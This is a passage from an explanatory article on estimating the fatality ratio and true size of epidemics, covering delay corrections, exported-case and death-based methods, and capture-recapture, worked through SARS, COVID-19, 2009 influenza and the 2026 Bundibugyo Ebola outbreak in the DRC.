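Ghani and colleagues applied this estimator to the SARS data as they would have stood on seven dates. It gave reasonable results from 30 April, when fewer than 40% of outcomes were unknown, but was too low before then. On 9 April its interval missed the eventual value, apparently because the pattern of deaths and discharges changed later that month. Another method, which fitted smooth curves to the times of death and recovery, did well until the end of April and then overestimated. Only the wide range, the equivalent of the 20.3% to 45.5% given above, contained the eventual value on all seven dates. Ghani and colleagues recommend publishing that range while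 more than 60% of outcomes are unknown, which is sensible, although a range that wide may not be very useful to a health minister.

The estimate also depended on which patients were included. Ghani and colleagues analysed 1,606 of the 1,755 cases, and their final ratio was 14.2%, compared with 17.2% for all 1,755. Most of the 149 people they left out had caught SARS in hospital while being treated for something else. The two ratios imply that about half of those 149 died.

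### The growth correction

All of that requires a record for each patient. In the first weeks of an outbreak, analysts often have only the total numbers of cases and deaths, but they can use the epidemic's growth rate in place of individual records.

Suppose new cases appear at a rate proportional to e^(rt), so that the cumulative number of cases C grows at the same rate r. A share p of patients die, after a delay s that varies between patients with probability density f(s). Deaths occurring today come from people who fell ill s days ago, when the number of new cases was smaller by a factor of e^(−rs). Averaging that factor over all possible delays gives

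u = ∫ e^(−rs) f(s) ds

Cumulative deaths are therefore p × u × C, and the crude CFR is p × u. Dividing it by u recovers p. If the delay follows a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the integral is (1 + r/b)^(−a), so

corrected CFR = crude CFR × (1 + r/b)^a

Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, derived the correction and tried it on SARS. Using only the totals and the growth rate up to 27 March 2003, they estimated the risk of death at 18.1%, with a 95% interval of 10.5% to 28.1%. Three weeks later, the crude ratio stood at 5.3%. However, the method overestimated the risk in the very first days of the epidemic.

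For Bundibugyo virus, a gamma distribution with a shape of 4.42 and a rate of 0.388 per day gives a mean delay of 11.4 days from first symptoms to death. The factor is then 1.7 if cases double every 14 days and 2.7 if they double every seven. Lipsitch and colleagues describe a rougher version that assumes the same delay for every death, so the factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings during the delay. With a delay of 11.4 days and a seven-day doubling time, that gives 3.1. The gamma version gives a lower factor because some patients die quickly, and in a growing epidemic they make up a large share of the deaths so far.

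The delay itself is easy to underestimate because, early in an epidemic, only the quick deaths have happened. Reporting delays looked too short for the same reason. *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* gives a mean of 8.6 days from hospital admission to death in the raw Wuhan data and 13 days after allowing for the epidemic's growth. With a fixed delay and growth of 14% a day, the factor would be 3.3 for the shorter delay and 6.2 for the longer one.

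Forecasters should be wary of a factor that large. In February 2020, *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues, 2020) gave a crude CFR of 2.5% for Hubei province and a corrected one of 18% (interval 11% to 81%). By 3 March, when new cases had fallen steeply, the crude ratio for the whole of China was 3.7%. The corrected estimate had been much too high. A likely reason is that the formula treats all growth in the case count as a sign of deaths still to come, but some of that growth came from testing milder patients.

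#### When nobody has died

The correction also changes what can be inferred from a run of cases without a death. Nishiura and colleagues treat the data as if only u × C patients had been ill long enough to count. Early in the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had 42 cases and no deaths, and the rule of three would put the upper limit for the CFR at about 7%. But cases were growing by 18% a day, and the mean delay from symptoms to death was nine days, so u was about 0.3. The 42 patients therefore counted as about 13, which raised the upper limit to 21%.

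### The death ratio in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

The correction can now be tried on the Ebola figures. The figures for 14 July come from the Congolese government's situation reports, those for 22 August from ESCMID, and those for 17 November from WHO.

| Data as of (2026) | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Crude CFR | Corrected for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 363 | 62 | 17.1% | 29–47% |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 38.4% | 52% |
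| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 | 47.9% | 57% |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 48.9% | 52% |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49.5% | 52% |

The first row uses doubling times of 14 and 7 days, and the second uses 25 days, the doubling time in the first half of July. From August, cases arrived at a fairly steady 60 to 80 a day, so the exponential formula no longer fits. With k new cases a day and a mean delay of m days, about k × m recent cases are too new to count, and the corrected ratio is deaths / (C − k × m).

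After correction for delay, the case fatality ratio (CFR) shows no lasting rise from July to December, so delay can account for nearly all of the increase in the crude CFR over those months.

The June ratio is harder to correct. Between 2 June and 2 December the crude ratio rose by 32 points. Delay explains 12 of those points if cases were doubling every 14 days, and 30 if they were doubling every seven. Chance adds less uncertainty than the choice of doubling time. The 95% interval for the corrected ratio is 23% to 35% with a 14-day doubling time and 38% to 55% with a seven-day one. The confirmed count was doubling about every five days, which would give a corrected ratio of 66%, but part of that growth came from laboratories clearing old samples. The correction depends on how recently the counted patients fell ill, and a backlog adds patients who fell ill some time ago.

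The June ratio was also low because few of the dead had been tested. As of 24 May, the authorities listed 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones. Later, many people who died at home were added to the confirmed count. Someone diagnosed only by a swab taken after death is counted as a case and a death at the same time, so there is no delay to correct for. If 60% of fatal cases had entered the June count that way, the correction at a seven-day doubling time would give a risk of death of 23% instead of 47%. The May figures suggest that the real share was much smaller, so 30% to 45% seems a fair estimate for the patients confirmed by early June. The rest of the rise would then have come from changes in whom teams tested, or from patients becoming more likely to die.

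#### Why half and not a third

Delay can't explain why the ratio settled near 50% when it was 33% in the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks combined. Where patients died may help explain the difference. In August, CIDRAP reported that 60% to 70% of deaths were happening outside treatment centres. In the three weeks before 17 November, WHO counted 720 deaths, 452 of them in the community. About 1,440 new cases were confirmed in a typical three weeks that autumn, so about half of the patients died. Excluding the 452 community deaths leaves about 990 patients, of whom 268, or 27%, died.

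Neither figure is the risk of dying from the disease. The 50% includes people found because they had died and leaves out those who recovered at home. If the true ratio were still 33%, 720 deaths would imply about 2,180 cases, so teams would have missed about 740 survivors, or one for every two cases they confirmed. That is quite possible in an outbreak where most transmission goes untraced. The 27% is biased the other way, because it leaves out anyone who dies before reaching a treatment centre. Lipsitch and colleagues call this survivorship bias, and because of it we can learn almost nothing about how well treatment works by comparing 27% with 50%.

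The figures by province also suggest selection. By 14 July, the crude CFR was 36% in Ituri and 59% in North Kivu. In Haut-Uélé, which the virus had only recently reached, 13 of 14 confirmed patients (93%) had died. The same virus is unlikely to kill 93% of the people it infects in one province and 36% in another. Local teams in Haut-Uélé had probably detected the outbreak there through deaths.

Uganda is the most useful comparison. ESCMID reports 20 confirmed cases and two deaths there, and officials declared the outbreak over on 27 August, so no outcomes are still pending. The fatality ratio is 10%, with an exact 95% interval of 1% to 32%. If the true risk for these patients had been 50%, the probability of two or fewer deaths would have been about 1 in 5,000. At 33%, it would have been 2%. The group was small, and the patients may have been younger or healthier. Still, Uganda stopped its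 outbreak, which suggests that it found most of its cases and found them early.

Early treatment would lower the actual risk of death as well as the measured one, so some of the gap between the two countries may be real. WHO's regional director for Africa said in August that patients were too sick for any meaningful intervention by the time they reached Bunia. The DRC's 50% is therefore probably high both because some survivors were never counted and because some patients died whom earlier care could have saved, but the available counts can't be used to separate the two effects.

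### What happens when a forecaster pools uncorrected data

A forecaster in early June could have correctly used Bayes' rule to combine the base rate with new data and still badly underestimated the risk of death, by counting 301 living patients as survivors. The historical record was 55 deaths in 169 cases, or 33%. Adding the 62 deaths in 363 new cases gives 117 in 532, or 22%. The later ratio was close to 50%, so the new data moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

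The table first corrects for growth by replacing the 363 cases with the number whose outcomes could be known by then (about 213 if cases double every 14 days and 133 if they double every seven). It also includes the weaker prior, equivalent to data from 12 patients, that allowing for variation between outbreaks would justify.

| June data | Alone | With the record at full weight (169 patients) | With the record worth 12 patients |
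|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 17% | 22% | 18% |
| Corrected, 14-day doubling | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Corrected, 7-day doubling | 47% | 39% | 45% |

Discounting the old outbreaks improved the prior, but it also gave the new figures more influence on the estimate. Because those figures had not been corrected, the estimate was worse than it would have been without the discount. A forecaster should therefore correct the data before deciding how much weight to give them.

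### Finding the people who were never counted

Waiting longer will not reveal the mild cases that a health system missed. To account for them, a forecaster needs data from a group of people who were tested for infection whether or not they had symptoms.

The early weeks of COVID-19 supplied two such groups. Several countries flew their citizens home from Wuhan and tested them, and Japan quarantined the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* with 3,711 people on board, all of whom had a test within the next month or so. Verity and colleagues used the flights to work down from the crude CFR in China to an IFR:

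| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths divided by laboratory-confirmed cases (1,023 in 44,672) | 2.29% |
| After correcting for delay and adding cases diagnosed without a test | 3.67% |
| After allowing for missed cases, by age and place | 1.38% |
| After using the flights to estimate all infections (IFR) | 0.66% |

Delay was a smaller problem than uncounted infections. Correcting for delay raised the estimate by more than half, and allowing for uncounted infections then cut the result by more than four-fifths. The third row depends on a strong assumption by Verity and colleagues that young people were scarce among reported cases because surveillance had missed them, not because they had escaped infection. They also assumed that outside Wuhan nobody aged 50 to 59 had been missed. If many had been, the true ratios would be lower. The fourth row depends on only six infected passengers among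 689, so its interval is wide, from 0.39% to 1.33%.

Deaths on the ship provided a check on the age-specific ratios. The passengers were much older than the population of China, so the ratios implied that 2.8% of those infected should have died by 25 March. Ten of 712 had died, or 1.4%, with an interval of 0.7% to 2.6%. Verity and colleagues suggest that the flights may have missed some mild infections or that the passengers had better care. The estimate was too high by a factor of two, but still good compared with the 18% for Hubei.

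But testing everyone does not remove the delay. In *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*, Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020) used data from 5 March and put the ratio on the ship at 0.6%, less than half the ratio 20 days later. They proposed a broad range of 0.25% to 3.0% for the disease in general and thought the lower end more likely.

Estimates from travellers also depend on how long a test can detect an infection. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a calculation, based on eight infections among 565 Japanese evacuees, that Wuhan had confirmed only 9.2% of its infections. That implied an IFR of roughly 0.5% to 0.7%. They then assumed that the test could detect an infection for five days or less and missed 20% to 70% of infections, which lowered the IFR to between 0.02% and 0.27%. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives an IFR of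 around 0.5% for the United States over the whole pandemic. Populations differ in age, but the first estimate looks much more accurate than the adjusted one.

#### Antibody surveys and severity multipliers

Antibody surveys test a sample of the population for signs of past infection. This gives an estimate of total infections, including those that case counts miss, which is the denominator of the IFR. Ghani and colleagues note that surveys after SARS found very few unrecognised infections, so the CFR and the IFR were practically the same. For COVID-19, surveys suggested that nearly 200 million Americans had been infected by February 2022. However, survey results come late, and they can be misleading while infection is rare. If 1% of people have been infected and the test wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about half of the positives are false and the estimated IFR will be about half the true value.

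Severity multipliers split the risk into steps that different sources can measure:

IFR = share of infected people who enter hospital × share of hospital patients who die

Hospitals can report early on what share of their patients die, and a survey or a few well-monitored districts can show what share of infected people enter hospital. If nearly all deaths occur in hospital, multiplying the two shares gives the infection fatality rate (IFR). In Goldwasser's figures for the original strain in the United States, about 4.5% of infected people entered hospital, so an IFR of 0.5% corresponds to about 11% of hospital patients dying. Someone who looked only at hospital patients would have thought the disease more than 20 times as deadly as it was. Both shares are uncertain, and the forecaster's estimate of the IFR has to reflect the uncertainty in each.

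The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how much a ratio can vary when nobody knows these multipliers. By 1 May, the United States had two deaths in 399 confirmed cases, a crude ratio of 0.50%, which Nishiura and colleagues corrected to 1.23%. With only two deaths, the interval around that estimate ran from 0.21% to 3.76%. By 10 June, Canada had four deaths in 2,978 confirmed cases of the same virus, and the same correction raised the ratio from 0.13% to only 0.18%. In July, *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic* (2009) put the worldwide ratio at around 0.5%, in the upper range of seasonal influenza. The corrected American estimate was almost certainly too high, since Verity and colleagues later described 1.38% for COVID-19 as substantially above the estimates for the 2009 pandemic.

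#### When the risk itself changes

Most of these methods estimate a single ratio for the whole outbreak, but the risk can change. Goldwasser cites global CFRs for COVID-19 of 3.6% for the original strain, 2.0% for the Delta variant and 0.7% for Omicron. A common way to follow such changes is to divide today's deaths by the cases of a few weeks ago. Goldwasser shows that this lagged ratio is biased when the risk is changing, because people who die on the same day fell ill over several weeks, and a single lag can't represent all of them. He proposes estimating the series of past risks together, using the full distribution of delays. In tests on real and partly simulated COVID-19 data, this method was consistently more accurate than the ratios.

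For the DRC, the most practical remedy may be to follow people whom contact tracers listed while they were still healthy and calculate the CFR among those who later test positive, as Lipsitch and colleagues recommend. Severe illness and death don't determine who enters this group. In November, only about 11% of new Ebola cases had a link to a known contact, but that is still about 50 patients a week. Six weeks of these cases would be enough to estimate the CFR to within about six percentage points, with far less selection bias than in the official count of 12,550 cases.

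## Estimating how many cases have been missed

Epidemiologists can also use the death ratio to estimate cases from deaths. If a disease kills a third of the people who catch it and 100 have died, about 300 have caught it, even if few of those cases were recorded. This was one of two methods that McCabe and colleagues used on 20 May 2026, five days after the Congolese government declared the Ebola outbreak. The other estimated cases from the number of infected people who had travelled to Uganda. They had little data: 516 suspected cases and 131 suspected deaths in the DRC, and two confirmed patients in Kampala who had come from Ituri.

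### Infected travellers abroad

When an outbreak is large, some infected people will cross a border undiagnosed, and a neighbouring country with working laboratories may find them. The exported-case method calculates how many infections at the source would produce the number found abroad.

Border posts between Ituri and Uganda recorded an average of 1,871 travellers a day, and Ituri has 4,392,200 residents. An average resident therefore had a chance of about 1 in 2,350 of crossing on any given day. McCabe and colleagues assumed that an infected person went undetected for 15 days, counting both the incubation period and the time from first symptoms to detection. The chance that an infected person would turn up in Uganda was then

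(1,871 / 4,392,200) × 15 = 0.0064

or about 1 in 157. Two cases in Uganda imply 2/0.0064, or 313 cases in Ituri.

The 95% interval runs from 39 to 870, because two exported cases are consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.25 to 5.6. A 10-day detection window gives an estimate of 470, and a 20-day window gives 235. Adding North Kivu to the source population raises the 15-day estimate to 412, because it has fewer border crossings per resident.

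The estimate of 313 infections is also out of date. If detection takes 15 days, the patients found by 20 May had caught the virus by about 5 May, so 313 is an estimate of total infections by that earlier date. With infections doubling every 14 days, the total would have been about 660 by 20 May.

#### Mexico in 2009 and Wuhan in 2020

The method had a mixed record before 2026. Christophe Fraser and colleagues used infected travellers to estimate that 23,000 people in Mexico (range 6,000 to 32,000) had caught the new H1N1 influenza by late April 2009. That was probably far too low. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues soon made a similar calculation from travellers returning to four countries and put the minimum number of infections in Mexico in April at 113,000 to 375,000. This was a minimum partly because those countries had missed some infected travellers.

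The estimate for Wuhan, which McCabe and colleagues used as their template, was more accurate. On 17 January 2020, Natsuko Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London had three exported cases to work from, two in Thailand and one in Japan. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people and sent 3,301 passengers abroad each day. Using a ten-day window, they estimated that 1,723 people had fallen ill by 12 January (interval 427 to 4,471), when the city had confirmed only 41 cases. Chinese health officials later reviewed 44,672 confirmed cases nationwide and found that 757 of those patients had fallen ill by 10 January and 6,174 by 20 January. Steady growth between those dates would give about 1,150 by 12 January, not counting people whose illness was never confirmed. The estimate was therefore close, and the official count was too low by a factor of at least 28.

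### Counting back from deaths

The other method uses a case fatality ratio (CFR), a growth rate and the delay from first symptoms to death. Dividing 131 deaths by a CFR of 33% gives 397 cases. The growth correction from the previous section accounts for patients who fell ill too recently to have died. For a 14-day doubling time it is 1.71, which raises the estimate to 678.

With so few data, McCabe and colleagues could not estimate the growth rate, so they tried three doubling times and three death ratios. Their model assumes that the outbreak grew exponentially from a single case, so each estimate of its size also implies a starting date. An outbreak that has reached C cases began log₂(C) doubling times earlier.

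| Doubling time | Cases if CFR is 26% | Cases if CFR is 33% | Cases if CFR is 40% | Implied first case (CFR 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,386 | 1,092 | 901 | About 10 March 2026 |
| 14 days | 860 | 678 | 559 | About 8 January 2026 |
| 21 days | 730 | 575 | 474 | Early November 2025 |

The published interval for the central estimate, 568 to 800, accounts only for chance variation in the number of deaths. The estimates in the table span a much wider range, which still doesn't account for errors in the death count.

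Those errors were probably large. The first version of the analysis, dated 18 May, used 88 deaths, which gives 456 cases with the same formula. Deaths that double every 14 days would rise by 10% in two days, or 22% in four, but the count rose by 49%. Most of the increase must have come from officials learning of older deaths.

Confirmed deaths would have been a worse basis for the estimate than suspected deaths. Epistorm's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a tracking page run from Northeastern University, listed 330 confirmed cases and 49 confirmed deaths on 31 May. With a 33% CFR and a 14-day doubling time, 49 deaths imply only 254 cases, fewer than laboratories had already confirmed. Suspected deaths gave a more plausible answer, but the list included some people who had died of other diseases and missed some who had died of Ebola. McCabe and colleagues assumed that officials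 recorded deaths more completely than cases. That is usually true, but most deaths in this outbreak occurred outside treatment centres, where they are easier to miss.

The method has worked where death records were reasonably good. Russell, Golding and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections*, applied a version of it to countries with more than ten COVID-19 deaths. They divided an assumed true CFR of 1.4% by each country's delay-corrected CFR. A country with a corrected CFR of 14% had presumably found a tenth of its symptomatic cases. The estimated share of symptomatic cases found in March 2020 ranged from 2.4% in Bangladesh to nearly 100% in Chile. The United Kingdom was finding only 3% to 10% of its cases, although it ran 80 tests for each new case, about three times the European average.

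Russell and colleagues compared their results with antibody surveys, and all the survey estimates fell within the model's intervals except the one from Denmark, where the model's estimate was too low. This is good evidence for the method, though not a very demanding test, because the intervals allowed for anywhere from 10% to 70% of infections being asymptomatic. Russell and colleagues also warned that the method underestimates the size of an epidemic wherever deaths go unrecorded.

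### How much the agreement was worth

McCabe and colleagues concluded that 400 to 900 cases had probably occurred in the DRC by 20 May, but they could not rule out more than 1,000. They wrote that the agreement between two independent methods strengthened the evidence that many cases had gone undetected.

Laboratories had confirmed 51 cases by then, and both methods gave estimates in the hundreds. Their agreement made the estimates more credible. Errors in border counts have little to do with errors in death reports, so both methods were unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 20 in the same direction.

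But the exported-case estimate was very unlikely to conflict with the other one, because its interval covers a 22-fold range and includes six of the nine estimates in the table. If the true number had been 678, the method would have predicted 4.3 exported cases, and two or fewer would have occurred by chance about 19% of the time. Finding exactly two was only 2.2 times as probable with 313 cases as with 678, so the two exported cases did little to narrow the range.

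The official list already had 516 suspected cases, which was also within the range of 400 to 900. The range therefore implied that officials were missing many patients only if many of those 516 people had other diseases. Many of them did, but neither method showed this.

An updated version used data up to 27 May, with three exported cases and a central doubling time of 10 days. According to Scientific American's *Just how big is the new Ebola outbreak?*, the estimates were 306 to 2,521 cases based on deaths and 282 to 1,345 based on exported cases. McCabe and colleagues again stressed that the two estimates broadly agreed. By then, the exported-case estimate had a more serious problem than the small number of exported cases.

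### Short trips and patients seeking care

The formula assumes that infected travellers stay abroad until someone detects them. That is reasonable for airline passengers from Wuhan, but many people in Ituri cross into Uganda in the morning and are home by evening. The formula also assumes that infection does not affect whether someone travels. *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* (Kim, Mills and Donnelly, 2026) showed that both assumptions were wrong here. According to Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* (2026), Kim recognised the problem from earlier work on the cruise ship MV Hondius, where cruise length affected the chance of detecting hantavirus while a visitor was still travelling.

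A border survey from March 2020 gave them the lengths of trips. Someone who will test positive 15 days after infection, and who goes to Uganda for half a day, will be there at the right moment only if the trip falls on the day of detection. A four-day trip allows about four days' leeway. A traveller who stays for weeks can leave on any of the 15 days. A simplified version of their calculation looks like this:

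| Trip to Uganda | Share of trips | Days on which leaving leads to detection there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 64.7% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A day to a week | 25.9% | 4 | 1.0 |
| More than a week | 9.4% | 15 | 1.4 |
| All trips | 100% | – | 2.8 |

The effective window is 2.8 days instead of 15, so each case found in Uganda implies more than five times as many cases at home as it would with the longer window. In the full calculation, which lets the time to detection vary, three exported cases imply 460 infections if all trips are long and 2,515 (interval 626 to 6,523) with the surveyed trip lengths. Half of the window comes from the 9.4% of trips that lasted more than a week, so a small error in that share would change the estimate considerably. The survey was also six years old.

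The second objection would lower the estimate. All 15 imported cases that Uganda had confirmed by 21 June were people who had gone there for medical care. People with Ebola symptoms were therefore much more likely to cross than the average resident, and the border counts do not measure how likely a sick person is to travel for treatment. In the 2020 survey, visits for health care made up less than 1% of trips. Kim and colleagues excluded these patients, which left no exported cases.

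With no exported cases, the best estimate is zero and only the upper limit is informative. Kim and colleagues put the upper limit at about 1,610 infections, reasoning that in a larger outbreak at least one infected person should have travelled to Uganda for ordinary reasons. They calculated this limit by dividing 1.92, the upper end of a 95% likelihood interval after zero events, by the chance of detecting an infected traveller.

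That limit is fairly loose, because when 1.92 exported cases are expected, the chance of seeing none is still 15%. The rule of three, which uses 3 instead of 1.92, would raise the limit to about 2,500. Either limit would be too low if infected people felt too ill for ordinary trips, and too high if they lived mainly near the border, where people cross more often.

Both objections seem right, and together they mean that the exported cases do little to show whether the outbreak had 300 cases or 1,500. The earlier agreement was partly luck, because ignoring trip length made the estimate too low and counting patients who travelled for care made it too high. Excluding those patients does discard some information, but using it would have required knowing what share of Ebola patients went to Uganda for treatment, which nobody had measured. If the share had been one in 200, for example, three such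 patients would have implied 600 cases.

### When the virus began to spread

Each death-based estimate implies a starting date for the outbreak, which is a useful check on the estimate. That date depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the outbreak. With a 10-day doubling time and a 33% CFR, the 131 deaths imply 821 cases and a first case around 12 February. Changing the CFR to 26% or 40% moves that date by only three days, but a doubling time of 21 days moves it back to November.

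Later evidence favours a doubling time near 10 days. *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 10 days from detailed case and testing records. Genetic analysis gives a similar figure from different data. Viruses accumulate mutations at a roughly steady rate, so the differences between samples show approximately when their last common ancestor existed, and the branching of their family tree indicates how fast infections were growing. *Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, 2026* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) describes an analysis of 139 genomes, led by the Congolese national laboratory, which estimated a doubling time of 11.7 days, with an interval of 6.8 to 17.5. It dated the common ancestor to 8 or 15 March, depending on the model, with uncertainty running from early February into April.

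An outbreak can start before the common ancestor of its sampled viruses. The virus may have passed through several people before the first split that left sampled descendants, and the ancestor's date would not reflect those infections. All but one of the 139 genomes came from Ituri, so sampling could also have missed an early branch elsewhere. A common ancestor in mid-March is therefore compatible with a first human infection in February.

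The US CDC also estimated when the virus passed from an animal to a person. ECDC reports the result as the end of January to mid-February, while Pačes and Liegertová report mid-to-late February. On this evidence, February is the most likely month, though late January and early March are possible. The 21-day doubling time would require a start in November, which looks very unlikely.

This also narrows the estimate of the outbreak's size on 20 May. With a doubling time of 10 to 12 days and a 33% CFR, the deaths imply about 740 to 820 cases, towards the top of the original range.

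### Fitting all the data at once

Instead of making separate estimates and seeing whether they overlap, a joint model looks for outbreaks that would explain all the data together. epiforecasts' *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026), by four modellers who updated it as new reports arrived, combined suspected and confirmed cases, suspected and confirmed deaths, and the cases and deaths exported to Uganda. (A language model drafted the code and analysis, which the modellers reviewed and revised.)

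Its core is a renewal equation, which calculates the day's new infections from earlier ones:

I(t) = R(t) × Σ g(s) × I(t − s)

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, R(t) is the reproduction number, and g(s) is the share of onward infections that happen s days after a person is infected. The model predicts each set of data from a proposed series of infections. It delays infections by the incubation period to get the dates of first symptoms, multiplies by a CFR and adds a further delay to get deaths, and applies a separate detection share to each reporting system. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the combinations of infections, CFR and detection shares that predict the reports well. The genetic evidence limits how late the outbreak can have started.

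A joint model carries the uncertainty about each quantity through to the final estimate. McCabe and colleagues had to present a separate estimate for each of nine combinations of growth rate and CFR, with no indication of how probable each combination was. A joint model weights the combinations by probability and gives one range.

However, it cannot separate quantities that always appear multiplied together. A hundred reported deaths are consistent with 300 completed cases if a third of patients die and officials record every death, and equally consistent with 600 if officials record only half of the deaths. More data on deaths would not show which explanation is right, so the choice between them depends mostly on the prior. Several of epiforecasts' priors came from McCabe and colleagues' report, so agreement between the two groups was not independent confirmation.

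On 13 June, the model estimated 2,321 to 8,011 infections so far (a 90% interval), or 3.0 to 10.2 times the 782 confirmed cases, according to ECDC. It estimated a CFR of 28% to 61% and a basic reproduction number of 1.29 to 3.06. These ranges are wide because the data were poor by then. The estimates depended mostly on the suspected cases and deaths, and the latest official figures for these were older than the confirmed counts.

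If infections doubled every 10 days, counting back 24 days from 13 June gives about 440 to 1,520 infections on 20 May. McCabe and colleagues' estimate of 400 to 900 therefore looks somewhat low, especially since it left out people still incubating the virus, but it was the right order of magnitude.

### The 2026 estimates compared

Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) estimated the outbreak's size on 22 May from four exported cases, three in Kampala and one in the Congolese city of Bukavu. The modellers simulated outbreaks of many sizes, with infected people travelling along known routes, and kept the simulations that produced the observed number of exports. Assuming health workers had detected every exported case, the median estimate was 1,047 infections. Assuming they had detected only half of eight exported cases, it was 1,944. Although this model is more elaborate, its estimate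 is still almost proportional to the number of exports, and the objection about patients seeking care also applies to its three Kampala cases.

In July, a senior WHO official said the outbreak could be two to four times as large as official data suggested, according to Reuters' *Congo Ebola outbreak still spreading largely undetected, WHO official says* (2026). In August, Africa CDC cited modelling by the Congolese national laboratory and Imperial College London that pointed to 10,000 to 15,000 cases, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026).

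| Data as of (2026) | Source | Estimated total | Confirmed cases | Estimate divided by confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | McCabe and colleagues | 400–900 | 51 | 8–18 |
| 22 May | Epistorm (medians) | 1,047–1,944 | 101 | 10–19 |
| 27 May | Scientific American (both methods) | 282–2,521 | 125 | 2–20 |
| 13 June | epiforecasts | 2,321–8,011 | 782 | 3–10 |
| About 10 July | Reuters (WHO official) | 3,600–7,200 | 1,792 | 2–4 |
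| 20 August | Xinhua (Africa CDC) | 10,000–15,000 | 5,105 | 2–3 |

Some of these totals are infections and others are cases, so small differences between rows mean little. The multiples that the groups published are even harder to compare because they use different baselines. ECDC lists 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported count for Imperial College in mid-May, 1.16 times for Epistorm, and 3.0 to 10.2 times for epiforecasts in June. The May multiples must refer to suspected cases, since laboratories had confirmed only a few dozen, while the June multiple refers to confirmed cases. When all the estimates are compared with confirmed cases, detection improved, even though the published multiples make it appear to have become much worse.

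That improvement affects how fast the outbreak appears to have grown. Between 22 May and 20 August, confirmed cases rose 50-fold, doubling every 16 days. The estimated totals rose only 5- to 14-fold, doubling every 23 to 38 days. If the estimates are roughly right, wider testing accounted for a substantial part of the growth in the official count.

#### Whether 30% to 40% was right

Africa CDC's two August statements differ slightly. If officials were detecting 30% to 40% of cases, the 5,105 confirmed cases imply a total of 12,800 to 17,000. If the total was 10,000 to 15,000, they were detecting 34% to 51%. The two ranges for the total overlap between about 12,800 and 15,000, and the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in the models. Officials also had reasons besides the modelling to think that many cases were going unnoticed. According to Health Policy Watch,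 Yap Boum of Africa CDC said that the symptoms are milder than those caused by the Zaire species, often without bleeding, and that teams had traced only about 16% of contacts.

The delay-corrected CFR of 57% for late August suggests a detection rate higher than 35%, unless many deaths also went unrecorded. If the true CFR was 33%, Russell and colleagues' method gives a detection rate of 33/57, or 58%. A detection rate of only 35% would mean either that the virus kills about 20% of patients or that officials were missing around 40% of deaths.

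There is some evidence that official counts have missed Ebola deaths. Reuters' *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026) found that gravediggers in Bunia were burying far more people than the recorded Ebola deaths could account for. *RDC* (2026), a news summary of the same investigation, puts the city's excess deaths in mid-2026 at seven times the official Ebola toll. Excess deaths include people who died of other causes, perhaps because they avoided clinics. But if even a third of them were due to Ebola, officials would have missed more than half of the city's Ebola deaths, and a detection rate of 30% to 40% could be too optimistic for Bunia.

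### Overlapping lists

Capture-recapture needs only two incomplete lists of patients from the same outbreak, whereas the methods above all need a figure from outside it, such as a death ratio or a travel rate. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch were marked.

Suppose a treatment centre's list has 200 patients, a community survey finds 150, and 60 people are on both. The treatment centre has found 60 of the survey's 150 patients, or 40%. If it has found 40% of all patients, the total is 200/0.4, or 500. In general,

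estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number on both lists

The two lists contain 290 different people, so 210 patients are on neither. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 420 to 580.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change a patient's chance of being on the other, but in an epidemic it usually does. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and half of them live where armed groups keep out both the treatment teams and the surveyors. Among the 500 who can be reached, the lists contain 200 and 150 people, with 60 on both, as before. The formula again gives 500, which leaves out everyone in the inaccessible area. This positive dependence between the lists makes the estimate too low. Severity has the same effect, because the sickest patients are the most likely to appear on every list.

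Analysts can test how much dependence between the lists would change the estimate. Let θ be the odds ratio between the lists, which is 1 if they are independent and greater than 1 if patients on one list are more likely to be on the other. With 140 people only on the first list, 90 only on the second and 60 on both, the number missing from both is θ × 140 × 90 / 60, or θ × 210. The total is 710 if θ = 2 and 1,130 if θ = 4. Analysts cannot estimate θ from two lists alone. With a third list, they can estimate the dependence between each pair, but they must still assume that there is no further dependence among all three.

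Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. It would arise if surveyors skipped households whose sick members had already gone to a treatment centre. Poor matching has the same effect. If misspelled names cause 10 of the 60 matches to be missed, the estimate rises from 500 to 600.

In the DRC, analysts would need named records from laboratories, treatment centres and burial teams, but the public data are not detailed enough. Global.health notes that its sources often lack details of individual cases, and that several official reports in August gave no figures by health zone. When officials combined provincial databases in July, some zones' totals rose and others fell, so matching records was difficult even for people with access to them.

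A cruder check is to look at who infected each new patient. If investigators can always identify that person, the share of these sources who are already confirmed cases estimates the share of all cases detected. Xinhua reported that fewer than 40% of cases in August had a known link to a confirmed case. That is consistent with Africa CDC's detection rate, but it is weak evidence. Missed links lower the estimate, but teams are also more likely to find people infected by a patient they already know about, which raises it.

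## Projecting the coming weeks and months

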